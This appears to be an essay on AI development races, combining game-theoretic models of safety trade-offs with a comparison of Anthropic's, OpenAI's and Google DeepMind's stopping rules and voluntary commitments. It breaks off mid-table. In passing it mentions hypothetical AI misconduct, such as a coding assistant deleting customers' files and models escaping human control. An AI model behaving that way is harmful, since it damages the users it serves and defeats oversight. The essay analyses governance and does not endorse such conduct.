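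In theory, the answer depends on how large the danger is compared with the profits from going faster. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, model two firms that can change speed at any time while safety research advances at a fixed rate *g*, measured as a fraction of the firms' top speed. A disaster becomes possible once the more advanced firm gets ahead of safety research, and it would end both firms' profits. A firm's own progress raises its profits at rate α, and its rival's progress lowers them at rate β. In the simplest version, the risk per unit of time is a constant λ whenever the leader is ahead of safety research, and there are three cases:

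- If λ is below (1 − *g*)(α − β), the firms cannot keep to a safe pace permanently, because either would gain by racing.
- If λ is between (1 − *g*)(α − β) and (1 − *g*)α, racing and pacing are both stable, as in a stag hunt.
- If λ is above (1 − *g*)α, pacing is stable and unrestrained racing is not.

With α = 2, β = 1 and *g* = 0.5, the two cutoffs are 0.5 and 1. If safety research speeds up to *g* = 0.9, they fall to 0.1 and 0.2. The firms then give up much less growth by pacing, so a smaller danger justifies it.

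Other models give less reason for hope. In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), players race "regardless of how large the catastrophe is". This can happen if a developer believes a rival will cause the same disaster anyway, because slowing down would not prevent it. A developer has more reason to slow down if doing so lowers the total risk, as it does in Fudenberg and Koh's model, where the risk depends on how far the leader has gone and the leader can stop.

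The players may also have different incentives because one is ahead. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models two countries and includes a case called "subversion", where the leader would rather pause and the laggard would rather race. The leader is likely to win anyway and fears a catastrophe, while the laggard sees a small chance to overtake. Assurance can't fix this, because the laggard would race even if it were certain that the leader had paused.

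### How a close rival limits safety

*Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents the best-known model of an AI race. Several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c* and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Safety slows a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works safely with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

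A team values its own safe win at 1 and a disaster at 0, whoever causes it. It values a rival's safe win at 1 − *e*, where *e* is enmity. At *e* = 0, a team doesn't care who wins safely, and at *e* = 1, a rival's safe win is as bad as a disaster.

Take two teams that know each other's capabilities, with the leader ahead by Δ. Call the leader's safety level *s*₁ and the laggard's *s*₂.

1. The laggard overtakes if its score is higher, which means that *s*₂ must be below *s*₁ − Δ.
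2. If it overtakes while giving up as little safety as possible, its expected payoff is just under *s*₁ − Δ.
3. If it stays behind, its expected payoff is *s*₁(1 − *e*), the chance that the leader succeeds times the value of a rival's success.
4. Staying behind is at least as good if *s*₁(1 − *e*) ≥ *s*₁ − Δ, which simplifies to *s*₁ ≤ Δ/*e*.

The leader wants as much safety as it can have without losing, so it chooses a safety level of min(1, Δ/*e*). The paper gives the same formula with only a brief verbal justification. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) derives the formula as a special case of a more general model and adds that the laggard chooses (1 − *e*) times the leader's level.

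If Δ = 0.2 and *e* = 0.5, the leader can sustain a safety level of only 0.4, which means a 60% chance of disaster. The laggard chooses 0.2 and would win if the leader became any more careful. Suppose the leader tried 0.6. The laggard could then win with a safety level just under 0.4, for an expected payoff of almost 0.4, compared with 0.3 for staying behind. So the leader can accept a 60% risk without being reckless, because every other choice is worse for it given what its rival is doing.

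Enmity is a slightly misleading name, because *e* depends on how bad a disaster would be as well as on how much the teams dislike each other. It is the gap between winning and losing, divided by the gap between winning and disaster. If new evidence doubles the second gap, *e* falls from 0.5 to 0.25. The leader can then raise safety to 0.8, which lowers the chance of disaster to 20%. Evidence of danger can therefore make a race safer if both teams believe it, even if nobody has the power to stop the race.

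More competitors raise the risk of disaster when capabilities are public, because the top two teams are likely to be closer in capability. The paper draws each team's capability at random between 0 and a maximum μ. With *e* = 1 and μ = 0.9, its formula gives a 70% chance of disaster for two teams and 85% for five.

### Adding a safety floor

An enforced minimum level of safety, which Armstrong and colleagues do not consider, is easy to add to their model. Suppose an authority requires both teams to keep *s* at 0.7 or above, with Δ = 0.2 and *e* = 0.5 as before. The laggard can no longer go below 0.7, so the leader can go up to 0.7 + 0.2 = 0.9 and still win. The chance of disaster falls from 60% to 10%.

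The leader's expected payoff rises from 0.4 to 0.9, and the laggard's rises from 0.2 to 0.45, because the laggard also benefits from avoiding a disaster. So a company may well be sincere when it asks the government to regulate its industry.

But both teams could want the rule and still be tempted to break it. If the leader trusts a promise alone and chooses a caution level of 0.9, the laggard can drop to 0.69, win, and raise its expected payoff from 0.45 to 0.69. The leader can work this out too, so choosing 0.9 would be unwise.

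A safety floor works badly if it binds only the leader. If the leader must keep its safety level at 0.7 and the laggard can choose its own, the laggard wins with a level just under 0.5. The chance of disaster is then about 50%, slightly better than with no rule, but the leader's expected payoff falls from 0.4 to about 0.25. A company considering a strict safety policy of its own has good reason to worry about this outcome.

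The floor also has to be high enough. The laggard already chooses 0.2 without any rule, so a floor of 0.2 or less changes nothing. And the authority has to be able to measure *s*, which is much harder for real AI systems than for a variable in a model. (A later section discusses what legal safety floors would require.)

This extension probably makes safety floors look better than they are, because in the model more safety automatically means less speed. In practice, a company could spend more on safety by serving fewer customers and still race as hard as before. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, models safety and speed separately, with each lab dividing its computing power between customers, safety research and research into more capable models. In this model, three racing labs take 18 months to get from AI that automates machine learning engineering to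 AI that surpasses human scientists in every field, with a 75% chance of catastrophe during that period. Making every lab devote a quarter of its computing power to safety lowers the chance to 53.6%. A common limit on capability research, set to maximise the labs' joint payoff, lengthens the period to 69 months and lowers the chance to 4.1%.

Gan takes the starting figures from another group's worked scenario and does not present them as estimates of the real risk, so the exact percentages mean little and the comparison is more useful. In this model, a safety audit without limits on speed does not slow the race, because each lab still gains just as much from getting ahead. If only one lab adopts the slower pace, its rivals slow down too, but not to the same pace.

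### When information about rivals helps

Armstrong and colleagues' most surprising finding is that teams may be safer if they know less. They compare teams that know nobody's capability (not even their own), teams that know only their own, and teams that know everyone's. Their formulas give these chances of disaster for two teams:

| What each team knows | Wide range of capabilities, high enmity (μ = 3, *e* = 1) | Narrow range, lower enmity (μ = 0.4, *e* = 0.5) |
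|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own capability | 15% | 82% |
| Everyone's capability | 30% | 73% |

In the first setting, a team that knows only its own capability cuts safety when that capability is low. A weak team wins only if both teams are weak, which is fairly rare. When capabilities are public, a strong leader also cuts safety if its rival is close behind, which happens more often than both teams being weak. In the second setting, every team that knows only its own capability has reason to worry. When capabilities are public, the leader at least has less reason to worry if the gap is large.

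This matters for public test scores because a developer's rivals can use them to judge roughly how far ahead or behind they are. If AISI's hacking tests show that two companies are nearly level, each may have more reason to hurry. But the model leaves out the main reason for running such tests, which is to learn how dangerous the technology is, because it assumes that teams already know exactly what risk they are taking. A published score can make the race more dangerous by revealing that the lead Δ is small, but it can also make the race safer by showing how bad a disaster would be, which lowers *e*. We can't tell from the theory which effect is larger.

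Emery-Xu and colleagues show that whether public information about teams' capabilities makes a race more dangerous depends on how reliably the better team wins. They add a decisiveness parameter *m*, so that a team whose score is higher by *d* wins with probability 1/(1 + exp(−*md*)). A lead of 0.2 gives a 55% chance of winning at *m* = 1, 77% at *m* = 6 and over 99% at *m* = 30. When luck plays a large part, cutting safety adds little to a team's chance of winning, so a team that learns its rival is close has less reason to do it. In their main example, public information is safer than private information when *m* is below about 6 and more dangerous above that.

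Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate the theory with two Cold War cases. In the late 1950s the US Air Force privately believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles, and the United States rushed to build its own. By 1961 the United States had 40 and the Soviets had 4. Credible disclosure might have prevented some of that build-up. The public launch of Sputnik, on the other hand, led the Americans to speed up a satellite programme that turned out to be only four months behind. These cases are a weak test of the theory.

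Races tend to be highly decisive when a new technology refines an existing one and everyone knows roughly how to build it. Frontier AI increasingly fits that description. In 2023, Emery-Xu and colleagues warned against hype about rapid progress, partly because experts thought human-level AI was decades away. That forecast is much less reassuring now. If the frontier AI race has become decisive, their model supports Armstrong and colleagues' worry about public scores.

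Both of these models have each team choose its safety level once. Real companies can watch each other and respond, so information can also help them detect cheating. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, a firm that breaks a shared pace can build up a lead of *L*(1 − *g*) before its rival finds out and reacts, where *L* is the time new AI models stay hidden before release. At intermediate levels of risk, the shared pace holds only if *L* is short enough. The paper suggests shortening this delay with embedded evaluators, who are outside assessors with continuing access inside a company. Public tests of finished models would shorten it much less, because most of the hidden period is over by then.

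In *Racing to Ruin*, better monitoring can backfire. Stopping is irreversible, so each firm would like its rival to stop first, and faster detection reduces what a firm loses by waiting for proof that the rival has stopped. If the firms only partly trust each other to be rational, a moderate improvement in monitoring can eliminate an outcome where both stop early, and a further improvement can restore it.

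Limited experimental evidence suggests that people respond more to their rivals than to the danger. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026), paired participants chose repeatedly between safe development, which moved them forward 1 step, and unsafe development, which moved them 1.5 steps but raised their chance of a setback. The maximum chance of a setback was 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group.

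The predictions registered in advance failed. People chose unsafe development about as often at 60% as at 90%, and their general attitude to risk did not predict their choices. In later exploratory analysis, people were more likely to choose unsafe development after their opponent had done so and when they were falling behind.

The participants were not running AI companies, the setback hurt only the person who took the risk, and exploratory findings often fail to replicate. Still, the results are a reason to doubt that telling a developer about a danger will have much effect if the developer thinks it is losing the race.

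### When promises help

*Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) is more optimistic about voluntary schemes. It uses evolutionary game theory, where players tend to copy whoever is doing well instead of calculating the best strategy. In the model, two teams race towards a large prize, and an unsafe team moves *v* times as fast as a safe one but loses everything with probability *p*.

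With *v* = 1.5, the model has three zones. If *p* is above about 78%, teams learn to be safe without any help. If *p* is below about 33%, taking the risk is better for the teams as a group, so punishing it would be over-regulation. Between these values, the teams would be better off if they were all safe, but left alone they tend to become unsafe.

Han and colleagues then let each pair of teams agree to be safe before they start. The agreement takes effect only if both accept, and a team that breaks it is slowed down as punishment. A team that refuses to sign is not punished. The arrangement reduces unsafe development in the middle zone and leaves teams free to take risks when the risks are low.

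The commitment works partly because teams that sign it play unsafe against any team that refuses, so refusing brings little advantage. It also works because teams that sign and then cheat are punished. Cheats do badly when a team can punish them without slowing itself down much. When punishing slows the punisher as much as the cheat, some teams sign, break their word and survive. An outside institution can do the punishing instead, with similar results, although weaker penalties are less effective in the middle zone.

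In this model, a voluntary promise helps when it is backed by a penalty. Teams choose whether to sign, but those that do face something close to a binding constraint. The September 2026 pact between AI companies and the White House is also voluntary, but it has no announced means of enforcement. The model also assumes that everyone can see who broke the agreement and that someone can slow the violator down. It is hard to see how OpenAI, for example, could slow Google down except by persuading customers, staff or a government to do it.

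The disasters in the model are also smaller than the ones most people fear from frontier AI, because only the developer that took the risk loses its winnings. The model's conclusion that some unsafe development is best for the group therefore does not apply to risks that fall on the public.

### One winner, one prize and costly safety

Armstrong and colleagues assume that the race has a single winner. *AI Risk Skepticism, A Comprehensive Survey* (2023) records the objection that capabilities keep improving, so there is no discrete point at which anyone has won. This fits the market so far, where several companies sell frontier models at once. The survey argues that the objection underestimates how valuable human-level or superhuman AI would be to whoever had it. Recursive self-improvement, where AI systems speed up the development of their successors, could also turn a small lead into a lasting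 one.

In Fudenberg and Koh's pacing model, firms race when the risk is low enough, even though there is no finishing line. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) find in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* that above a critical market size, firms race even though reaching the goal has negative expected value for them.

The winner also need not take the whole prize. Roussel and colleagues find that when the winner's advantage is smaller, a less severe catastrophe is enough to make a mutual pause stable. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, sharing the winnings would reduce *e*, the enmity between teams. An agreement to split future profits could therefore make the race safer without anyone measuring safety, though the teams would have to trust each other to pay.

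The assumption that only the winner can cause a disaster is too optimistic, because a company in second place also trains and releases powerful models. Emery-Xu and colleagues consider a version of the race where the loser's precautions matter too. It is more dangerous because each side bears less of the consequences of its own carelessness. When nobody knows anyone's capability, enmity is 0.9 and both sides' precautions matter equally, each team chooses only 55% of the safety it would have chosen if only the winner's precautions counted, unless complete safety was already the best choice.

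The most doubtful assumption is that safety only slows developers down. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) points out that safety is hard to separate from product quality. A coding assistant that deletes its customers' files is both unsafe and hard to sell, so fierce competition should lead companies to invest in preventing many kinds of accident. But the same paper argues that companies neglect research on rare catastrophic risks, and it cites reports of leading firms rushing their dangerous capability evaluations. Unlike deleted files, a slightly higher chance of a catastrophe that has never happened is hard for customers to notice.

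Suppose that in the race model each unit of safety reduces speed by only half a unit, because better products make up for the other half. The laggard then has to give up twice as much safety to close the same gap, and the leader can maintain a safety level of 0.8 instead of 0.4. If better products made up for all the lost speed, there would be no trade-off. For safety work that prevents rare catastrophes, the loss is probably closer to the full unit that Armstrong and colleagues assumed.

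A company could also make the whole field more dangerous by going faster, even if it keeps every precaution it has promised. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that racing leaves researchers less time to study AI systems at each level of capability, so they know less about safety when the next level arrives.

### The race to the top

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) accepts that commercial pressure creates a real race to the bottom, but argues that competition can also reward caution directly, and that this "race to the top" is a powerful way to counteract the pressure. In this race, rivals copy a responsible practice because they want the same staff, customers and press coverage.

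His main example is recruitment. He writes that many people have joined Anthropic because of a particular practice, and that he asks them to give that reason to the companies they turned down. Once a few have done so, the other companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. He says something similar sometimes happens with customers and the media.

This mechanism is plausible because a small number of researchers can make a large difference to a frontier company, and many of them care about safety. But Amodei gives no figures and names no practice that a rival adopted for this reason. Taking an interest in a practice is also easier than adopting it, particularly if doing so would delay a release.

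The mechanism should work best for precautions that outsiders can see and that take little time, such as publishing a safety framework. It should work much less well for a decision not to train a more capable model, because the company would fall behind competitors and outsiders might never learn of the decision. Independent testing could help by making more precautions visible. A capability score alone would not help, because it shows how powerful a model is, which may attract customers.

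Amodei admits a tension in the strategy, because a leading company can do more to raise others' standards but also accelerates the field. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, makes this his main objection. He argues that Anthropic is racing to superintelligence in order to race to the top, and so encourages its rivals to do both. He thinks this is a poor trade because he considers even Anthropic's "top" woefully inadequate. He also notes that, by Amodei's own account, a company can exert some of the same influence from second place, which weakens the case for leading.

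Mowshowitz's smaller worry about recruitment is that people who want a job at Anthropic have an incentive to praise whatever it values, which may mislead other companies about what candidates care about. He thinks the effects are usually good anyway. But if the praise is partly insincere, a rival may stop responding to it once it notices that it can hire well without the practices candidates praise.

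The two men disagree mostly about how much safety is enough and how much Anthropic speeds up its rivals. Amodei doesn't claim that the race to the top is sufficient. In the same essay, he calls for legislation that would include speed limits on AI development, which would be unnecessary if competition for staff and customers alone could hold companies back.

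## The stopping rules companies have written for themselves

In September 2023, long before Amodei asked for legislation, Anthropic published a policy under which it would pause development and deployment if its safeguards fell behind its models' capabilities. OpenAI and Google DeepMind soon adopted similar policies. Each contained stopping rules, meaning conditions under which the company would not train, use or release a model.

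The companies have revised these rules often. By July 2026, Anthropic had published nine versions of its policy, and Google DeepMind listed four versions of its own. Whether a company will keep its rules is most uncertain when competition gives it a reason to change them.

### How an if-then commitment works

Under an if-then commitment, if a test shows that a model has capability X, the developer must have safeguard Y in place or stop work. METR introduced the idea in 2023, according to its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. Such commitments appeal to people who disagree about how dangerous AI will become. Someone who thinks no model will ever help a novice make a bioweapon loses nothing by promising to stop if one does, and the same promise matters to someone who expects such a model next year.

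A typical rule, from OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), requires the company to protect a model against misuse before releasing it if the model could give someone with basic technical training meaningful help in making a known biological weapon. Such a rule has a threshold, a test, a safeguard and a decision-maker, and usually an exception. A company can loosen any one of these without changing the others.

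Anthropic's first policy treated a model's ability to survive and copy itself without human help as a threshold for stronger safeguards. In October 2024 Anthropic turned that threshold into a checkpoint, which leads to more testing and faster preparation rather than stronger safeguards. According to the changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company had decided that the level of ability it first chose did not justify those safeguards. That may well be right, but it is hard for outsiders to tell whether Anthropic changed the threshold because it was mistaken or because it was inconvenient.

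A company can also keep the threshold and relax the test. Anthropic's first policy called for testing every three months, with a sixfold buffer between current models and the danger level. The October 2024 version extended the interval to six months and dropped the buffer, because the science could not support such precise predictions. In its log of changes, Anthropic (2026) admits that its last round of tests under the old rule was three days late and that some tests lacked basic elicitation techniques. It says that rushing had made the tests worse, which is a fair reason for a longer interval. Google DeepMind has "alert thresholds" that a model should reach before it becomes dangerous. If a model reaches one and the company judges that it is still far from the danger level, the company may move the alert threshold.

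Companies can also change the safeguards they set for themselves. On 14 May 2025 Anthropic narrowed the security standard for ASL-3, its next level of protection, so that the standard no longer required stopping sophisticated insiders from stealing a model. Eight days later Anthropic turned on ASL-3 for the first time, for Claude Opus 4. It argued that the main danger at this level came from large numbers of users getting around the model's restrictions, and that only a few employees could steal the model.

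The decision-maker may be free to ignore the experts. At OpenAI, an internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the evidence and makes recommendations, but the chief executive or a delegate appoints its members, makes the final decision and can decide without the group. The board can reverse that decision. Exceptions can also let a company go ahead without breaking its own rule, and the most important ones concern rivals.

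Small weaknesses in the five parts add up. If each part has an independent 90% chance of working when a dangerous model appears, all five will work only about 59% of the time.

### What companies promised in Seoul

In May 2024 sixteen companies, including Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, xAI and China's Zhipu AI, agreed to a shared version of this logic. The British and South Korean governments announced it at the Seoul summit as the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Each company promised to:

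- assess the risks of its frontier models before deploying them and, "as appropriate", before and during training;
- set thresholds at which severe risks would be "deemed intolerable" unless adequately mitigated, and monitor how close its models are to them;
- explain how it will keep risks within those thresholds, including by securing the parameters of unreleased models;
- decide in advance what to do if a model reaches a threshold, and continue developing or deploying it only if the company assesses that the remaining risk would stay below the threshold;
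- in the extreme, "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if mitigations cannot keep the risks below the thresholds.

The companies also promised to assign responsibility for all this internally, to be open about it except where that would increase risk or reveal too much commercially sensitive information, and to publish a safety framework by the next summit, in France. (The next section covers how many did.)

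The last promise on the list is strong because it covers development as well as release and makes no exception for a company whose rivals are going ahead. But each company sets its own thresholds. It should seek "input from trusted actors", including its home government "as appropriate", but it doesn't need approval from the government or anyone else. The company also judges for itself whether the remaining risk is below the thresholds.

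Suppose company A calls it intolerable for a model to help novices make a known virus, while company B only calls it intolerable for a model to help experts design a new one. Both train a model that helps novices but is little use to experts, and neither can find safeguards that work. Company A has to stop, but company B can release its model without breaking its word. The text also allows companies to change their approach as the science develops, provided they publicly explain why.

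### The three frameworks compared

The table compares Anthropic's policy and OpenAI's framework with Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026).

| | Anthropic, version 3.4 (July 2026) | OpenAI, version 2 (April 2025) | Google DeepMind, version 3.1 (April 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Threshold** | Known types of chemical and biological weapons; novel ones; misaligned AI in high-stakes settings; automated research | "High" and "Critical" levels for biology and chemistry, hacking, and AI self-improvement | "Critical" levels for weapons, hacking, manipulation and AI research, with lower "tracked" levels for some risks |
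| **Test** | No fixed tests; an overall assessment in a Risk Report every three to six months | Automated tests, with deeper studies if the advisory group wants them | "Early warning" tests before a new model's first external release |
| **Safeguard** | The company's own plans, plus a "strong argument" for safety that it recommends to the whole industry | Enough to "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm | Enough to bring the remaining risk to an "acceptable level" |
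| **Training** | A duty to delay only in two situations, both of which depend on rivals | Halt at Critical until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards | Security measures apply, but deployment safeguards are not a condition of further development |
| **Internal use** | Risk Reports cover the riskiest internal models | Safeguards against misalignment before large-scale internal use of a model with High hacking ability | Deployment safeguards only for high-risk internal use of models that pass AI research or misalignment levels |
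| **Who can approve or waive** | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer; also the board and a trust if the case depends heavily on rivals' risks | Chief executive or delegate; the board can reverse | An internal governance function |
| **If a rival goes ahead without safeguards** | No promise to delay | May lower its safeguards on stated conditions | May count the rival's model as a reason why its own release adds little risk |

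OpenAI has the clearest stopping rule, which is to "halt further development" at the Critical level. For hacking, a model is Critical if, for example, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help. But OpenAI itself sets the standard for resuming development, and as of April 2025 it had not done so. It expected to update the framework before any model became Critical.

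By 7 August 2026, OpenAI had determined that its Astra model might be Critical. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published eleven days later, still described the revision as future work. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) declared the model Critical and its safeguards sufficient for release. OpenAI slowed some training in between, as a later section discusses, but it was still working out what the rule required when the rule was already supposed to apply.

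OpenAI has since argued for earlier checks. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) says developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, the stage where a model learns from rewards. If OpenAI makes this a firm rule, its main check will come during training instead of just before release.

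Google DeepMind's rule does much less to slow a race. If a model becomes capable of helping with a biological attack, Google must reduce the risk before releasing it outside the company, but it can keep using the model internally and training it further without the safeguards required for release. Google must have adequate security to continue development, but it can decide that its existing security is adequate, for example because it matches what other companies do. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a review of the framework, welcomes the higher security standard but describes the governance section as thin and the external accountability as limited.

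Anthropic's current policy mostly requires reporting. The company must explain how dangerous its models are and why it thinks the benefits justify the risks. If it finds that an internal model poses significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research than any it has publicly analysed, it must publish an analysis within 30 days. An outside reviewer must examine the report if it covers a model that has passed the automated research threshold and the public version leaves out important information. The reviewer can criticise the company in public but cannot stop it.

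### How Anthropic's promise to pause became conditional

Anthropic originally promised to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before reaching the next danger level, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the British research group GovAI. The promise always had exceptions. The 2023 text let Anthropic loosen it in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state developing AI so recklessly that it threatened an imminent catastrophe. From October 2024, a footnote let Anthropic consider weaker safeguards if any other developer crossed a threshold without equivalent protection.

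That revision retained Anthropic's main promise not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards. In March 2025 the company dropped a supporting promise to define the tests for each danger level before its models reached the level below. It said this promise was unnecessarily complex because dangerous capabilities do not arrive in neat groups.

The unilateral promise ended on 24 February 2026 with version 3.0. Anthropic (2026) presented the rewrite as a way to keep what had worked, fix what had not and make its decisions more transparent. In the policy itself, Anthropic attributes the change to a collective action problem. Total risk depends on every developer, so if one careful company pauses while the others continue, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful company would lose its ability to do safety research on the best models. Anthropic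 adds that this situation "has not yet arisen" but looks likely enough to prepare for.

This argument is stronger if Anthropic really is more careful than its rivals. Every company can believe that about itself, and if they all act on it, none of them pauses. Anthropic also describes its old promise as applying "without regard to" what other developers did, but the footnote already made an exception for careless rivals. The rewrite moved that exception to the centre of the policy, so it was less of a reversal than it appeared.

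Two promises to delay remain, and both concern models that have passed the automated research threshold:

- **If Anthropic is clearly ahead**, with clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it will delay as needed until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. The promise ends if Anthropic no longer believes that it has a significant lead.
- **If every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, is careful**, and Anthropic has strong evidence of this, it will delay as needed to match or exceed their safety.

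Neither promise applies if Anthropic has a close rival that is careless, or if it can't tell how careful its rivals are. Anthropic may still pause, and in April 2026 it revised the policy to say so more clearly. In other cases it would "strongly consider" a pause but has not promised one.

This is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's promise in Seoul not to develop a model if it could not keep the risks below its thresholds. Anthropic could reply that the Seoul text let companies change their approach if they publicly explained why, as Anthropic did.

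The automated research threshold has become very important because neither promise to delay applies below it. A model reaches the threshold if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI progress doubles in speed and automated research probably contributed. Doubling means making two years' progress in one, so if models normally improve by a factor of 9 in a year, measured in equivalent computing power, they would have to improve by a factor of about 81. Progress must also be twice as fast as in the best extended period without much help from AI.

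In July 2026 Anthropic clarified that this part of the test depends on the overall speed of progress. If AI tools double the pace of research while a chip shortage halves it, progress continues at the old rate and the model does not meet the test, however much the company depends on it. Anthropic argues that the two effects might continue to cancel out, and that the threshold should capture the start of dramatic recursive self-improvement. That is reasonable to measure, but if chips become plentiful again, progress could speed up sharply before the promises to delay have had any effect.

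### Whether rules that companies can rewrite are worth having

Defenders of if-then rules think the rules make a pause easier to justify. A company that stops whenever someone is worried will lose customers to rivals for nothing if the worry turns out to be wrong. If it stops after a specified test result instead, it at least has evidence to show its investors. Anthropic also says its policy has succeeded in forcing staff to do safety work that would otherwise lose out to commercial priorities. It has inside knowledge of this, but it is not a neutral judge of its own policy.

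The frameworks have also influenced the law. GovAI credits them with laying a foundation for rules in California, New York and the European Union. Zhang, Kodama and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*, report that California now requires every large frontier developer to publish and follow a framework. They recommend that China make such frameworks compulsory too. China already has a voluntary model, which Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI proposed in July 2025. It sets "yellow lines" that call for more protection and "red lines" that can lead to limits on development or release.

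Law can also lead a company to address a risk it had dropped from its own framework. OpenAI removed persuasion from its Preparedness Framework in April 2025, saying that the risk did not meet its definition of severe harm. But the EU's code of practice for AI developers includes "harmful manipulation" as one of four risks, and OpenAI's separate 2026 *Frontier Governance Framework* has a section on it.

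A law that makes companies follow their own rules also gives them a reason to write weaker ones. Anthropic uses separate documents to address legal requirements that go beyond its scaling policy. This separation lets a company keep its most ambitious aims out of any document a court could enforce.

Critics object that a company can rewrite its own rules when they start to constrain it, and often cite OpenAI's 2025 revision. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI had previously said it would not release any model above "medium risk", but would now consider releasing a "high risk" model with appropriate safeguards, and even a "critical risk" one if a rival had already released something similar. OpenAI explained that the "low" and "medium" levels had played no practical part in its work.

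The timing of Anthropic's revisions also gives critics some support. Anthropic added the insider exemption eight days before it first needed the standard. On 10 February 2026, two weeks before the major rewrite, the company wrote that it was becoming "increasingly difficult" to rule out that its models had crossed an older version of the AI research threshold. It judged that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed that threshold, but published a report on the model's sabotage risk anyway.

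Changing a threshold as models approach it is weak evidence of bad motives, because that is when a company will study the threshold most closely and notice its flaws. But that is also when the public most needs the rule to hold. Critics do not have to show bad faith, because a developer that honestly keeps finding good reasons to change its rules will not be much more constrained than a cynical one.

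Other critics think the rules would be too weak even if nobody changed them. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* argues that OpenAI has committed to little, because it doesn't say how confident it must be that its safeguards work. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* objects that the framework covers only specific dangers that someone has already named and can measure. OpenAI's strictest rules do apply only to measurable dangers, which makes the rules easier to follow but means that a danger OpenAI has not learned to measure cannot trigger them.

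### Whether a promise should depend on what rivals do

A company that makes an unconditional promise to stop will be under great pressure to break it, because stopping would put the company at a disadvantage if rivals kept going. This is a good argument that a conditional promise is more honest. Google DeepMind similarly says that some of its own safeguards would protect society effectively only if all relevant organisations offered similar protection.

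But the case depends on the kind of danger. If a terrorist can already get help from a rival's unprotected model, a second unprotected model of similar ability probably adds little risk. This isn't true of a model that might escape human control. If two careless developers each have an independent 10% chance of losing control of a model, the chance that at least one does is 19%, so the second developer adds nine percentage points, nearly the ten it would add alone.

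Google DeepMind's framework partly reflects this difference. Its list of reasons for accepting the remaining risk of misuse includes what other companies' public models can do and how well they are protected. The equivalent lists for AI research and misalignment don't include other companies' models, although Google can still compare its security with that of other companies. Anthropic makes the collective action argument about catastrophic risks in general, and the two promises to delay that it kept concern automated research. For models that could automate research, a rival's carelessness gives a company much more reason to worry about falling behind than to think that going ahead adds little risk.

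The clauses also differ in what happens when it is unclear what rivals are doing. OpenAI may lower its safeguards only if it can "rigorously confirm" that a rival has released or developed a dangerous model without comparable safeguards. It must also judge that the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk, announce the change publicly, and stay more protective than the rival. If the facts are unclear, the stricter rule stays in force. Anthropic has to match its competitors only if it has strong evidence that they are careful, so it has no duty to wait when the facts are unclear. If each of four such competitors had an independent 90% chance of being careful, the chance that all four were careful would be only 66%, which is too low to count as strong evidence.

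OpenAI's clause should therefore work better between companies that both adopt it. If two companies start with the same safeguards, neither can lower them first, because each would need the other to have done so already. But if a third company without such a rule released a poorly protected model, both could lower their safeguards to just above its level, provided they judged that this added little risk. If both companies instead had policies like Anthropic's, they could both wait or both go ahead without breaking a promise.

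A clause about rivals can be a sensible exception to a stopping rule if the company has to prove that the exception applies and a rival's carelessness has already created the danger. Anthropic's version of the rule is an honest account of what the company is willing to promise, but it stops binding the company when a close rival is careless, which is when a race is most dangerous. Anthropic does make it harder to use this freedom quietly. If the risks from other companies' models play a major part in a decision to go ahead, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group of trustees with no financial stake in Anthropic, must both approve the Risk Report. If Anthropic judges the industry-wide risk to be high, it must also explain how its safeguards compare with its competitors' and what it has done to encourage regulation.

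## Whether companies have kept their voluntary commitments

A company may fail to keep its promises even if it never changes them. The White House commitments of 2023 are a good test case because sixteen companies eventually made the same eight promises, and Wang and colleagues compared each company's public record with them.

### Scoring the White House commitments

Wang and colleagues based each of their 30 yes-or-no indicators on a phrase from the commitments. With 16 companies, this meant 480 judgements.

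In the security commitment, for example, companies promised to protect their unreleased model weights (the model's parameters). The researchers split this into three indicators: whether the company keeps the weights in a secure environment, whether it has a programme to detect insider threats, and whether it limits access to the staff who need it. Anthropic scored 67%. It earned the first two points because its published policy describes security practices and an insider-risk programme. It missed the third because the policy discusses access controls in general without stating that they restrict access to the weights.

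Two researchers separately scored every company on every indicator and agreed on 363 of the 480 judgements (about 76%). The whole team then settled the rest. Wang and colleagues attribute much of the disagreement to the ambiguous wording of the commitments. They counted only what companies had published themselves by the end of 2024, not leaks or press reports.

The average score was 53%. OpenAI came first with 83%, followed by Anthropic (80%), Google (77%) and Microsoft (73%). Apple came last with 13%, though it signed ten months after the second-latest group. The averages for the eight commitments varied just as widely:

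| Commitment | Average score |
|---|---|
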